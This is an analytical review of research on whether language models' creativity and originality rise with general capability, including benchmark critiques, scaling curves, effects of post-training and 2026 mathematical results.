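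Lu and colleagues' results for size depend heavily on their choice of proxy. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active at any moment. Total parameter count correlates with creativity at 0.69, and active parameter count at 0.37. Among the 20 mixture-of-experts models, neither count correlated significantly with creativity.

#### Telling a model to be creative and letting it reason

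Beaty and colleagues also ran two experiments that varied the conditions for the same model. In one, they told 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective". In the other, they switched on reasoning mode, which makes a model work through a problem before it answers, in 10 different models. If the tests measure creativity and not reasoning, the instruction should matter more than the reasoning mode.

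They report an effect of 1.40 for the instruction and 0.34 for reasoning, and describe the effect of reasoning as about a quarter as large. The measure is

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

so it depends on how consistently the models change as well as on how much. Suppose that the instruction raises scores by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and that reasoning also raises them by 0.20, but with a standard deviation of 0.59. The effects would then be 1.4 and 0.34 even though the average gain is the same. The reported figures show that the models responded much more consistently to the instruction. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 92 percent of models would improve with the instruction and 63 percent with reasoning. They don't show that the average gain was four times as large.

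The experiments also used different models, which makes their results harder to compare. The instruction to "be effective" may lead a model toward conventional answers, so the first experiment has no neutral baseline. With only 10 models, an effect of 0.34 is not statistically significant if each model counts as one data point.

These experiments used five tasks instead of the 67 datasets. People had also done the tasks, which included alternate uses for objects and short stories. Software scored the answers for novelty and for variety, and telling a model to be creative means asking for nearly the same qualities. Across 80 models, the ranking on the five tasks correlated at just 0.56 with the main AGC-Bench ranking. Mistral's small Ministral 8B rose from 69th to 3rd, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to 80th. Reasoning could therefore have a very different effect on the main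 score.

The best of the 201 human participants scored 0.65 on these tasks, and the best of the 80 models scored 0.53. Scores on the five tasks were also more closely related among the models than among the people, so a model's score on one task was a better guide to its scores on the others than a person's was.

### Single tasks and broad averages

*C* seems to conflict with *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at almost the same time and tested 17 models on eight tasks, including NeoCoder. Models that did well in one domain often did not do well in another. Novelty scores were especially inconsistent, and some were negatively correlated with each other. For example, the surprise in a model's stories had a correlation of −0.25 with the share of new techniques in its programs.

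The table gives the average scores in each domain, from 0 to 1, for the 7 large models that companies run on their own servers and the 10 smaller models that researchers can run themselves.

| Domain | Large models | Smaller models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (coding and math) | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Creative writing | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Divergent thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

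Larger models seem to have a small advantage in divergent thinking and a much greater one in tasks where an answer has to be correct. Hou and colleagues say that the large models have no significant advantage in divergent thinking, and the best large model is only slightly ahead of the best smaller one (0.768 to 0.736). But the averages differ, and an ordinary t test on the 17 published scores gives a p value of about 0.001. This p value is too low because models from the same company are not independent.

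Weak correlations between single tasks are compatible with a strong general factor, because Beaty and colleagues analyzed averages. With 67 datasets in six domains, each domain averages about 11. Averaging reduces whatever is peculiar to one dataset and leaves what they share. If every pair of datasets has the same correlation r, the correlation between two averages of k datasets is:

r(averages) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

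With k = 11, a correlation of only 0.24 between single datasets produces a correlation of 0.78 between domains. A single factor would then explain 81.5 percent of the variance in the six domain averages but only about 25 percent of the variance in the 67 datasets. A model's average storytelling score predicts its average joke score well, but its score on one storytelling benchmark might be a poor predictor of its score on one joke benchmark.

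The same arithmetic can account for most of the difference between AGC-Bench and LiveIdeaBench. The AGC-Bench score has an ordinary correlation of 0.67 with the Intelligence Index, and Ruan and colleagues also report ordinary correlations. If the datasets have a correlation of 0.24 with each other, the average of 67 of them has about twice the correlation with capability that a typical single dataset has. A single dataset would then have a correlation of about 0.34 with the Index, close to the 0.357 that Ruan and colleagues found with one task.

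This calculation assumes that all the datasets are equally related, which is surely not true, and it doesn't show that LiveIdeaBench is a typical dataset. But the results of the two studies could reflect the same relation. General capability may predict how creative a model is across many tasks while predicting any particular kind of creativity poorly.

The scoring method probably matters as well. For 58 of the 78 datasets in AGC-Bench, the main score comes from a formula. Some formulas check whether an answer exactly matches the expected one, and others count the words or phrases it shares with a reference text. Such scores favor a model that gives the right or expected answer, so they should rise with general capability. They can also penalize an unexpected answer that a person would find creative. LiveIdeaBench has no correct answers, and its fluency score rewards a model for not repeating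 itself, which capability tests don't measure.

Beaty and colleagues found that a single factor also emerges from just the datasets scored by LLM judges, where it explains 85.5 percent of the variance. The general factor is therefore not just a product of scoring formulas, but its correlation with capability could still be, at least in part. Calculating that correlation separately for the judged datasets would help show whether it is.

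Range restriction may also contribute, because Ruan and colleagues took their models from the top of the LiveBench ranking, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would have to cut the spread of capability by more than half to reduce a correlation of 0.67 to 0.36, and their sample still ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model to some of the strongest models of early 2025.

### No test for a breakpoint

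None of the three teams tested for a breakpoint. Lu and colleagues ranked eight models. Ruan and colleagues discussed the threshold hypothesis, including the studies by Jauk and by Weiss, but calculated one correlation for the whole sample. Beaty and colleagues also reported correlations across all models. The same correlation can result whether creativity rises steadily with capability or levels off partway.

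The rank correlations that Beaty and colleagues emphasize are even less informative about a bend. Suppose four models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation between capability and creativity is 1 whether their creativity scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 2, 2.1 and 2.2, although creativity almost stops rising after the second model in the second case.

The relation between intelligence and creativity may not be a straight line. Beaty and colleagues compared creativity with 14 measures from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index, and the rank correlation was higher than the ordinary correlation for every measure. If both scores followed bell curves, the rank correlation should be slightly lower. A curve that flattens at high capability could produce this pattern, but so could a curve that becomes steeper, or a few models with unusually low scores.

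Beaty and colleagues have released the scores of individual models, so other researchers could look for a breakpoint. With 74 models and an overall correlation of 0.67, an ordinary test would almost certainly detect a plateau that began at average capability, and would detect one that began at the top quarter of models about 79 percent of the time. If the plateau began 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, the equivalent of an IQ of 120, only about seven models would be above it, and the test would detect it 28 percent of the time. These figures assume that the plateau's location is known in advance and that the models are independent, so the real chances of detection would be lower.

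## Whether stronger language models produce more original work

Language models have become far more capable since 2023. If originality rises with capability, newer models should do better than older ones on the divergent thinking tests that psychologists give people. The first studies to check this found little or no improvement, but their tests and comparisons have serious weaknesses.

### Creativity scores from 2023 to 2025

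In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models, all now well behind the strongest, in February and March 2025. They used the Alternate Uses Task and the Divergent Association Task (DAT), in which a participant lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software scores the list by the average distance in meaning between its words.

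Haase and colleagues converted the scores to percentiles by comparing them with the scores of 8,907 people on the DAT and 151 on the Alternate Uses Task. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | DAT percentile | Alternate Uses percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 23 | 72 |

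Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. They compared GPT-4o's DAT score, at the 43rd percentile, with the 83rd percentile that David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. But GPT-4o is a different model, and the best models of 2025 roughly matched GPT-4's score.

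On the Alternate Uses Task, the average originality rating for five objects rose from 3.22 in March 2023 to 3.67 in 2025. This increase is large, at 1.41 standard deviations, but the comparison used about five ratings from each year, too few to confirm it. Haase and colleagues treat the result as no change because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The two tests also rank the models' creativity differently. Across the 14 models, the published averages on the two tests have a correlation of about −0.48. With so few models, this could be chance, but it gives no sign that the tests measure the same ability.

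Haase and colleagues also report that only 3 of 1,061 responses to the Alternate Uses Task, or 0.28 percent, reached the top 10 percent of human responses. This figure is probably misleading. They asked for 100 uses at a time, which should have produced thousands of ideas, so each "response" is probably the average of a whole list. An average over dozens of ideas is rarely extreme, even if the best idea is very good.

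#### One hundred thousand people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 English-speaking people on the DAT. Each model took the test 500 times. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the higher-scoring half of people, which on a bell curve lies at about the 79th percentile. Newer versions of GPT-4 did not consistently do better than older ones, and GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse than the original GPT-4.

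A modest trend would be hard to see in such data because estimates for a single model vary widely. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 outperformed 96 percent of people when it always chose its most probable next word. Cropley put it at the 83rd percentile. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that it beat 72 percent of people, and only after they raised its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The studies used different settings and samples of people.

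A high DAT score also probably doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70 percent. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4 percent. The DAT scores each list separately, so giving almost the same good list every time doesn't lower a model's score.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) also criticizes the test for mainly capturing novelty rather than usefulness. The study compares models with two programs that are not creative, one that draws random words from a dictionary and one designed to get a high score. If such programs do well, a model's high score is weak evidence of creativity.

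*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models outperformed the average person in most comparisons of divergent thinking, although the best people still did better than the models.

### Diminishing returns from size

In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for a curve, which the teams behind NeoCoder, LiveIdeaBench and AGC-Bench had not done. They used 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Each model took the DAT 700 times and wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, given only the title and year. Software scored the summaries by the distance in meaning between their words.

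Zhuo and colleagues fitted the equation

score = a + b × log₁₀(size) + c × log₁₀(size)²

while adjusting for the family each model belongs to, such as Llama or Qwen. If c is negative, each tenfold increase in size brings a smaller gain than the one before. They estimated c at −2.87 for the DAT and −0.29 for the plot summaries, and both estimates were significant. The table shows what the two equations predict for OpenAI's family, taking size in billions of parameters, the only unit that gives sensible scores.

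| Parameters | DAT score | Plot summary score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| 10 billion | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| 100 billion | 78.1 | 73.0 |
| 1 trillion | 75.1 | 73.2 |
| Human average | 80.9 | 72.6 |

The evidence that DAT scores flatten as models grow is stronger than the evidence that they decline. The DAT equation predicts that scores peak at about 96 billion parameters and then fall, but any equation of this kind with a negative c eventually turns down. The equation also has to fit three very small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and the term that makes the curve steep for these models also pulls it down for large ones.

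Size also matters less than who built the model. At the same size, Mistral's models score 12.6 points higher on the DAT than Alibaba's Qwen models, more than the whole gain from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues had to estimate the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although leaving those models out did not change the pattern. The most important limitation is that the curve plots scores against size, not general capability, so it could flatten because additional parameters add less and less capability, even if originality rises steadily with capability.

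Creativity can also appear to rise with model size when only correctness does. *CreativeBench* (2026) tested programs written by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models wrote more programs that worked, but the novelty of their programs fell or leveled off. If a score multiplies the share of working programs by their average novelty, a small model with 20 percent working programs and a novelty of 0.5 gets 0.10. A large model with 60 percent and 0.4 gets 0.24, so it scores higher even though its programs are less original.

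### Training that narrows a model's answers

Post-training is one reason a more capable model might not be more original. A model trained only to predict text can continue a prompt in many of the ways a person might. Post-training rewards the answers that raters prefer or that turn out to be correct, which makes those answers more likely and others less likely. This helps when a question has one right answer, but it can narrow the range of answers when a question has many.

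*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, before and after post-training. It tested two sizes of the model and four versions of post-training. Since the underlying model is the same, the differences come from the post-training.

When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favored 7, while the base model, which had no post-training, chose much more evenly. They also had the models play Rock Paper Scissors and Hide and Seek against a program that was given the probability of each of the model's moves, so only an unpredictable player could do well. People then compared four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and personal preference.

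The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter versions that took part in all three tasks. Game scores are wins minus losses per 100 rounds, and the last three columns show how many of the four contests each version won.

| Version | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide and Seek | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
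| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | −33.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Post-training made the model more predictable in the games, but unpredictability isn't the same as creativity, since a random string of letters is also unpredictable. The poems are more relevant. The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only once in 81 times if each version were equally likely to win. This suggests that post-training reduced originality, but four short poems are limited evidence. Readers also liked the base model's poems least, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. If a creative poem has to be good as well as new, post-training may have made the model less original without making it less creative overall.

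West and Potts found that model versions with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to do worse at the tasks requiring unpredictability. But the plot mixes base and post-trained models, and the more capable models were also trained differently, which could produce the downward slope by itself. The pooled sample of Russian and Emirati students has the same problem. The slope therefore isn't enough to show that capability harms originality beyond some point.

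The narrowing also depends on how developers train the model. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. Directly reinforcing the model's successful answers improved its creativity at first, but reinforcing more of them began to undermine it. The researchers then trained a separate model to prime the one that answers. This made the answers more varied and maintained or improved their quality, even with answering models that weren't used in the training.

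### Similar answers from different models

A narrow range of answers matters more if every model shares it. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after the researchers controlled for differences in structure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a large set of open-ended prompts. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes that paper as finding that single models repeated themselves and that the similarity between different models was even stronger.

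*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined that second study. Jiang and colleagues had reported that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, but several methods of analysis contradicted this. Jiang and colleagues had also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which exaggerates the effect because any two metaphors about time resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

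Wenger and Kenett's result is less open to this objection because people and models took the same tests. But it does not show that any single answer is unoriginal. If 20 models all propose grinding a brick into red pigment, a rater who sees only one of the answers might score it highly because it is unusual compared with what people write, even though it is ordinary compared with the other 19. Whether newer models are more original may therefore depend on whether researchers compare their answers with those of people or of other models.

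### Combining familiar ideas

Many new ideas are unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task to measure how a model's ability to combine ideas changes with its size. They represented concepts as points in a network, connected by labeled links, and trained small models on the individual links. A model then had to find a path from one concept to another that used certain labels and avoided others.

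The score for a valid path is:

creativity = (1 + required labels) × (1 + forbidden labels) × (length + surprise)

if all the adjustable weights are 1. The first two terms measure utility and the last measures novelty. Surprise is higher when the labels on the path are rare. Suppose a path has three links whose labels make up 10, 20 and 5 percent of all labels. Its surprise is the average of −ln(0.10), −ln(0.20) and −ln(0.05), which is 2.3. With one required and one forbidden label, the score is 2 × 2 × (3 + 2.3) = 21.2. A path that breaks either rule scores 0.

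Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. Larger models scored higher, mainly because they made fewer mistakes, such as inventing links that do not exist. But at every size, novelty fell as the number of rules increased. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that this trade-off persists as models grow and casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

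This conclusion goes well beyond the data. The largest model had about 100 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. Some trade-off is also unavoidable. Each additional rule eliminates some paths and adds none, so even a perfect solver could not find a more novel path under more rules. The experiment does not show that language models lose more novelty than they have to.

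In a 2026 revision, *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro and colleagues tested full-size language models on Kombine, a benchmark that asks for associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things. People scored below nearly every model on all three tasks, though the participants weren't chosen for their creativity. When models had to invent new concepts, they often came up with the same properties as other models.

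*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, have a correlation of 0.61 with Kombine scores but only 0.18 with LiveIdeaBench scores. More capable models are therefore clearly better at the creative task in Kombine but hardly better at the one in LiveIdeaBench.

### Cropley's mathematical ceiling

If Cropley is right, more capability cannot make language models highly original. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, Cropley argues that the way these models produce text limits their creativity to the boundary between amateur and professional work. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the argument, which has five steps:

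1. A creative product is both effective and novel. With each rated from 0 to 1, creativity is effectiveness times novelty, or C = E × N.
2. A language model writes by choosing likely next words. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well but is completely expected, while "red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense.
3. Novelty is therefore the inverse of effectiveness, or N = 1 − E.
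4. Creativity is then E × (1 − E), which is highest when E is 0.5 and can never exceed 0.25.
5. A score of 0.25 corresponds to the boundary between everyday creativity and professional expertise.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E. The same limit would apply to a novelist whose work obeyed that equation, so Cropley needs the equation to hold for language models but not for people. Dolan reports that the equation is a linear simplification, so Cropley assumed it rather than measured it.

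Measurements contradict Cropley's equation. If novelty were exactly 1 − E, novelty and E would have a correlation of −1. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between ratings of originality and utility for answers to the Alternate Uses Task, so the trade-off is real but far from complete. If both ratings follow bell curves, about 17 percent of the answers would be above average in both, compared with none under Cropley's equation. *CreativeBench* describes novelty and quality in programs as largely independent.

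The argument also draws a conclusion about whole works from the probability of single words. If a model writes 100 words, each with a probability of 0.9, every word is predictable, but the probability of the whole passage is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A long text can therefore be very improbable even if it contains no surprising phrase like "red wrench".

Finally, Cropley assumes that a model simply writes down probable words, but a model can also make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 attempts have a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. That answer can be effective despite being improbable, because it was chosen for passing the check.

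According to Dolan, Cropley said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but "An LLM never will." One clear counterexample would refute that claim. The University of South Australia (2025) also quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture.

### The mathematics of 2026

A counterexample came six months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Because the proof is correct, its effectiveness on Cropley's scale should be 1. The scale would then give it a novelty of 0, even though nobody had found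 such a proof in 80 years.

In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

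In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the company's AI, Claude, found the proof. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

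These results are creative in the usual sense of being new and useful, and they are far beyond amateur level, which refutes Cropley's ceiling. A model can reach a new theorem through a new idea or by combining known methods more persistently than people have. Both are creative, but counting solved problems does not distinguish between them.

The results also make it unlikely that originality stopped rising when DAT scores did. GPT-4 did about as well on the DAT in 2023 as the best models that Haase and colleagues tested in 2025, yet it solved only a sixth of NeoCoder's easy programming problems. Listing unrelated words is a very different task from proving a theorem, and the human studies likewise found that creative achievement need not level off when creative potential does.

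### Research tasks without a proof to check

Language models are less impressive in ordinary research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

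This is compatible with the mathematical results. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof, so a model can try something unlikely and discard it if it fails. When no such check exists, the model has to pick its best idea itself, and Epoch AI's results suggest that current models do this poorly. A model that relies on its first attempt is also relying on what was most probable to begin with, which is the situation Cropley describes. This explanation is speculative because the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

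Epoch AI's test also shows that models with similar general capability can differ widely in the quality of such work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Fable's work averaged 82 percent and Astra's 65 when Epoch graded it by hand. The grades measure overall quality, not just originality, and a comparison of two models can't establish how capability and quality are related on average across many models.

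### Why the achievements do not give a slope

To estimate how much originality increases with capability, and whether that rate changes as models get stronger, researchers would have to give the same problems to weaker and stronger models under the same conditions. The mathematical results don't allow this comparison because they come from a few of the strongest models, which worked on different problems with different amounts of human help.

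Even a count of problems solved by successive models would be hard to interpret. Suppose the difficulty of OpenAI's 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and a model makes progress on every problem below its level. The October model's count of 372 then determines its level, and the curve gives the count for a model at any other level.

| Ability compared with the October model | Problems |
|---|---|
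| 2 standard deviations lower | 2 |
| 1 standard deviation lower | 40 |
| The same | 372 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | About 1,500 |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the count rises by 38, then by 332, then by more than 1,100. A sudden burst of discoveries could therefore come from steady improvement. It could also come from improvement that has begun to slow, since a gain of only half a standard deviation would still raise the count from 372 to about 820.

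Mathematics creates a further problem because it tests reasoning as well as originality. Many benchmarks of general capability include mathematics problems. If the measure of creativity also counted success at mathematics, scores for capability and creativity would rise together even if the models' stories, designs and hypotheses had become no more original.

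## What a sound test on language models requires

Testing the threshold hypothesis on language models requires giving the same creative tasks to many models, both weak and strong. Repeating the human studies with models as participants would not be enough, because both IQ and the usual creativity tests depend on facts about people.

### A scale to replace IQ

An IQ score is informative partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, checked whether the same is true of language models. They collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 among people. A single general factor explained 66 percent of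 the variance, while in people it usually explains 40 to 50 percent.

A score for general capability therefore makes sense for models. The tests correlate strongly partly because they are long and have little random error, and partly because the selection is narrow and includes no spatial tests. But even the six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63.

It is less clear what the factor measures. Ilić and Gignac call it general ability, not intelligence, because the tests may mostly measure what a model has learned and not how well it solves unfamiliar problems. They chose three tests to measure the latter. One of these, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two, which are mathematical. Several of the human studies used Raven's matrices, which require reasoning and little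 knowledge, so a bend on a scale of learned knowledge would be a different finding from theirs.

The general factor also doesn't supply the reference population that models lack. A model 1.33 standard deviations above the average of these 591 models, which date from early 2024, would probably be near the bottom of a sample from late 2026. Researchers could instead state a threshold as a score on a fixed test, such as 80 percent on MMLU-Pro, which would at least keep its meaning when new models appear.

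However, percentages don't measure ability in equal steps. In the invented example below, creativity rises by 10 points with each step in ability, but the capability test gets too easy for the best models.

| Ability | Capability test | Creativity | Creativity gained per 10 points on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | – |
| 1 | 73% | 20 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 30 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 40 | 14.3 |

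Creativity seems to accelerate only because the capability scores bunch up near 100 percent, and it would seem to level off if the creativity scores bunched up near their maximum instead. By convention, psychologists scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, but no such convention exists for models. A bend in the relationship between capability and creativity is therefore convincing only if it also appears with harder tests and other reasonable ways of scaling the scores.

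### Eighty models are not eighty independent cases

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slightly altered copies of others. To remove these copies, the researchers first grouped models with nearly identical features. They then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and changing 20 or fewer characters would turn one name into the other. These steps, along with the disappearance of some models from the site, eliminated 85 percent of the sample.

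Names are a crude guide to which models are related, since two developers can retrain the same model and give the results unrelated names. The remaining models had a median size of 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B, so many of them may descend from it. The results were similar in larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but this doesn't make the models independent. Including near-copies can leave a correlation unchanged while making it look much more precise than it is.

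Models from different companies can be related too, because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's answers. For example, DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B belongs to two families because it is an Alibaba model that DeepSeek retrained on answers from its larger R1 model.

A rough formula shows how much information is lost:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × p × q)

Here n is the number of models and m is the number in each family. Within a family, p is the correlation between models' capability, and q is the correlation between the parts of their creativity that capability doesn't explain. Suppose 80 models come from 10 families of eight, and p and q are both 0.6. The effective number is 80 / (1 + 7 × 0.36), or about 23. If the study finds a correlation of 0.6 between capability and creativity, treating the 80 models as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval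 of 0.44 to 0.72, but the interval should be about 0.25 to 0.81.

The problem is worst among the 20 highest-ranked models in AGC-Bench, which come from only six companies. They include Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 Fast, which appear to be the same model running at different speeds. Beaty and colleagues rank the fast version 6th and the other 14th, so small differences in rank near the top mean little.

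Differences between model families can also create a bend in the relationship between capability and creativity. If one company makes most of the strongest models and trains them to give cautious, conventional answers, creativity will level off where that company's models begin, regardless of how capability itself affects creativity. A human study had the same problem because it pooled Russian and Emirati students.

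### Creativity tests that work differently for models

Fluency is a poor measure for a language model. A model doesn't tire, so the length of its list of ideas mostly depends on how many the prompt requests and how much text the model may write. The Hong Kong result, which rests on fluency alone, therefore has no useful counterpart among models. A test could instead count the different, good ideas a model gives when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests such as "Tell me a riddle", does roughly this by giving little credit to an answer that is essentially the same as an earlier one.

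A different problem with the Divergent Association Task is that a computer program can score well without retrieving words the way people do. Chen and Ding explain that the task is valid for people because they retrieve words through networks of associations, which makes distant words hard to find. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* reports that nouns drawn at random from a dictionary outscored every family of models tested, at every temperature. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, a simple program that keeps adding distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people.

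That study gave several such tests to 55 models and compared the scores with seven benchmarks of creative work. The Divergent Association Task predicted creative writing even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge and reasoning. But neither it nor any other test significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the task, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

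The choice of creativity measure can even reverse the result. The table shows the same study's correlations between each of the seven benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Users prefer the model's writing | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | An LLM judge prefers the writing | 0.77 |
| Kombine | Original and useful combinations | 0.61 |
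| Mazur Creative Writing | Good stories that include required elements | 0.47 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Good research ideas | 0.18 |
| NoveltyBench | Varied answers of good quality | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Varied answers | −0.59 |

More capable models write stories that users prefer, but they also repeat themselves more. A researcher who plotted only one of these benchmarks could report that creativity rises steeply with capability, hardly changes, or falls, depending on which one they chose.

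The correlation of 0.87 needs careful interpretation. Capable models may write more creatively, but users may also prefer their writing because it follows instructions and contains fewer mistakes. A creativity score that mostly reflects these qualities will rise roughly linearly with capability and could hide a plateau in originality.

The researchers also worked out how well any test can predict the part of a benchmark that capability doesn't:

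independent prediction ≤ v × √(1 − R²) + |R| × √(1 − v²)

Here v is the correlation between the test and the benchmark, and R is the correlation between the benchmark and capability. For a test that predicts the Arena ranking perfectly, v is 1, so the limit is √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49. The square of this limit, about 24 percent, is the share of the variation in Arena scores that is left once capability is removed. The Remote Associates Test, in which the taker finds one word that links three others, had a correlation of 0.62 with the Arena scores. Once capability was adjusted for, its correlations with all three writing benchmarks were between 0.08 and 0.28, and none was significant, so for models it is closer to a capability test than a creativity test.

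### Prompts, leaked questions and judges

A person has one score on a test, apart from random error, but a model's score depends on how the researcher runs the model. In AGC-Bench's experiment, telling models to be creative raised their scores. Temperature is harder to standardize. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* found that raising it increased novelty in some model families and reduced it in others, so giving every model the same temperature is not necessarily fair. Researchers should test several prompts and temperatures, and decide in advance how to combine the results.

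Test questions may also have been in a model's training data. If creativity questions leaked, a model can repeat an answer it has seen, and the answer will look original. Leaked capability questions could create a false threshold. If a model's capability score rises from 70 to 80 because it has seen the answers, its point on the scatterplot moves right but not up. When this happens mainly to the strongest models, the line flattens at the high end of capability, as it would with a real threshold. Questions written after the models finished training would avoid the problem.

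Judging the answers is harder still. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 both to write additional test questions and to score the answers. This is cheap, but it makes the result depend heavily on GPT-4's standard of creativity.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind NeoCoder, examined how reliable such judges are in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*. When they ran a judge three times on the same item, its verdicts were consistent in only 40 percent of cases. When they asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20 percent of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones. For research papers, the judge's ratings of a paper's contribution correlated at only 0.16 with those of human reviewers, and the best judge reached 0.23.

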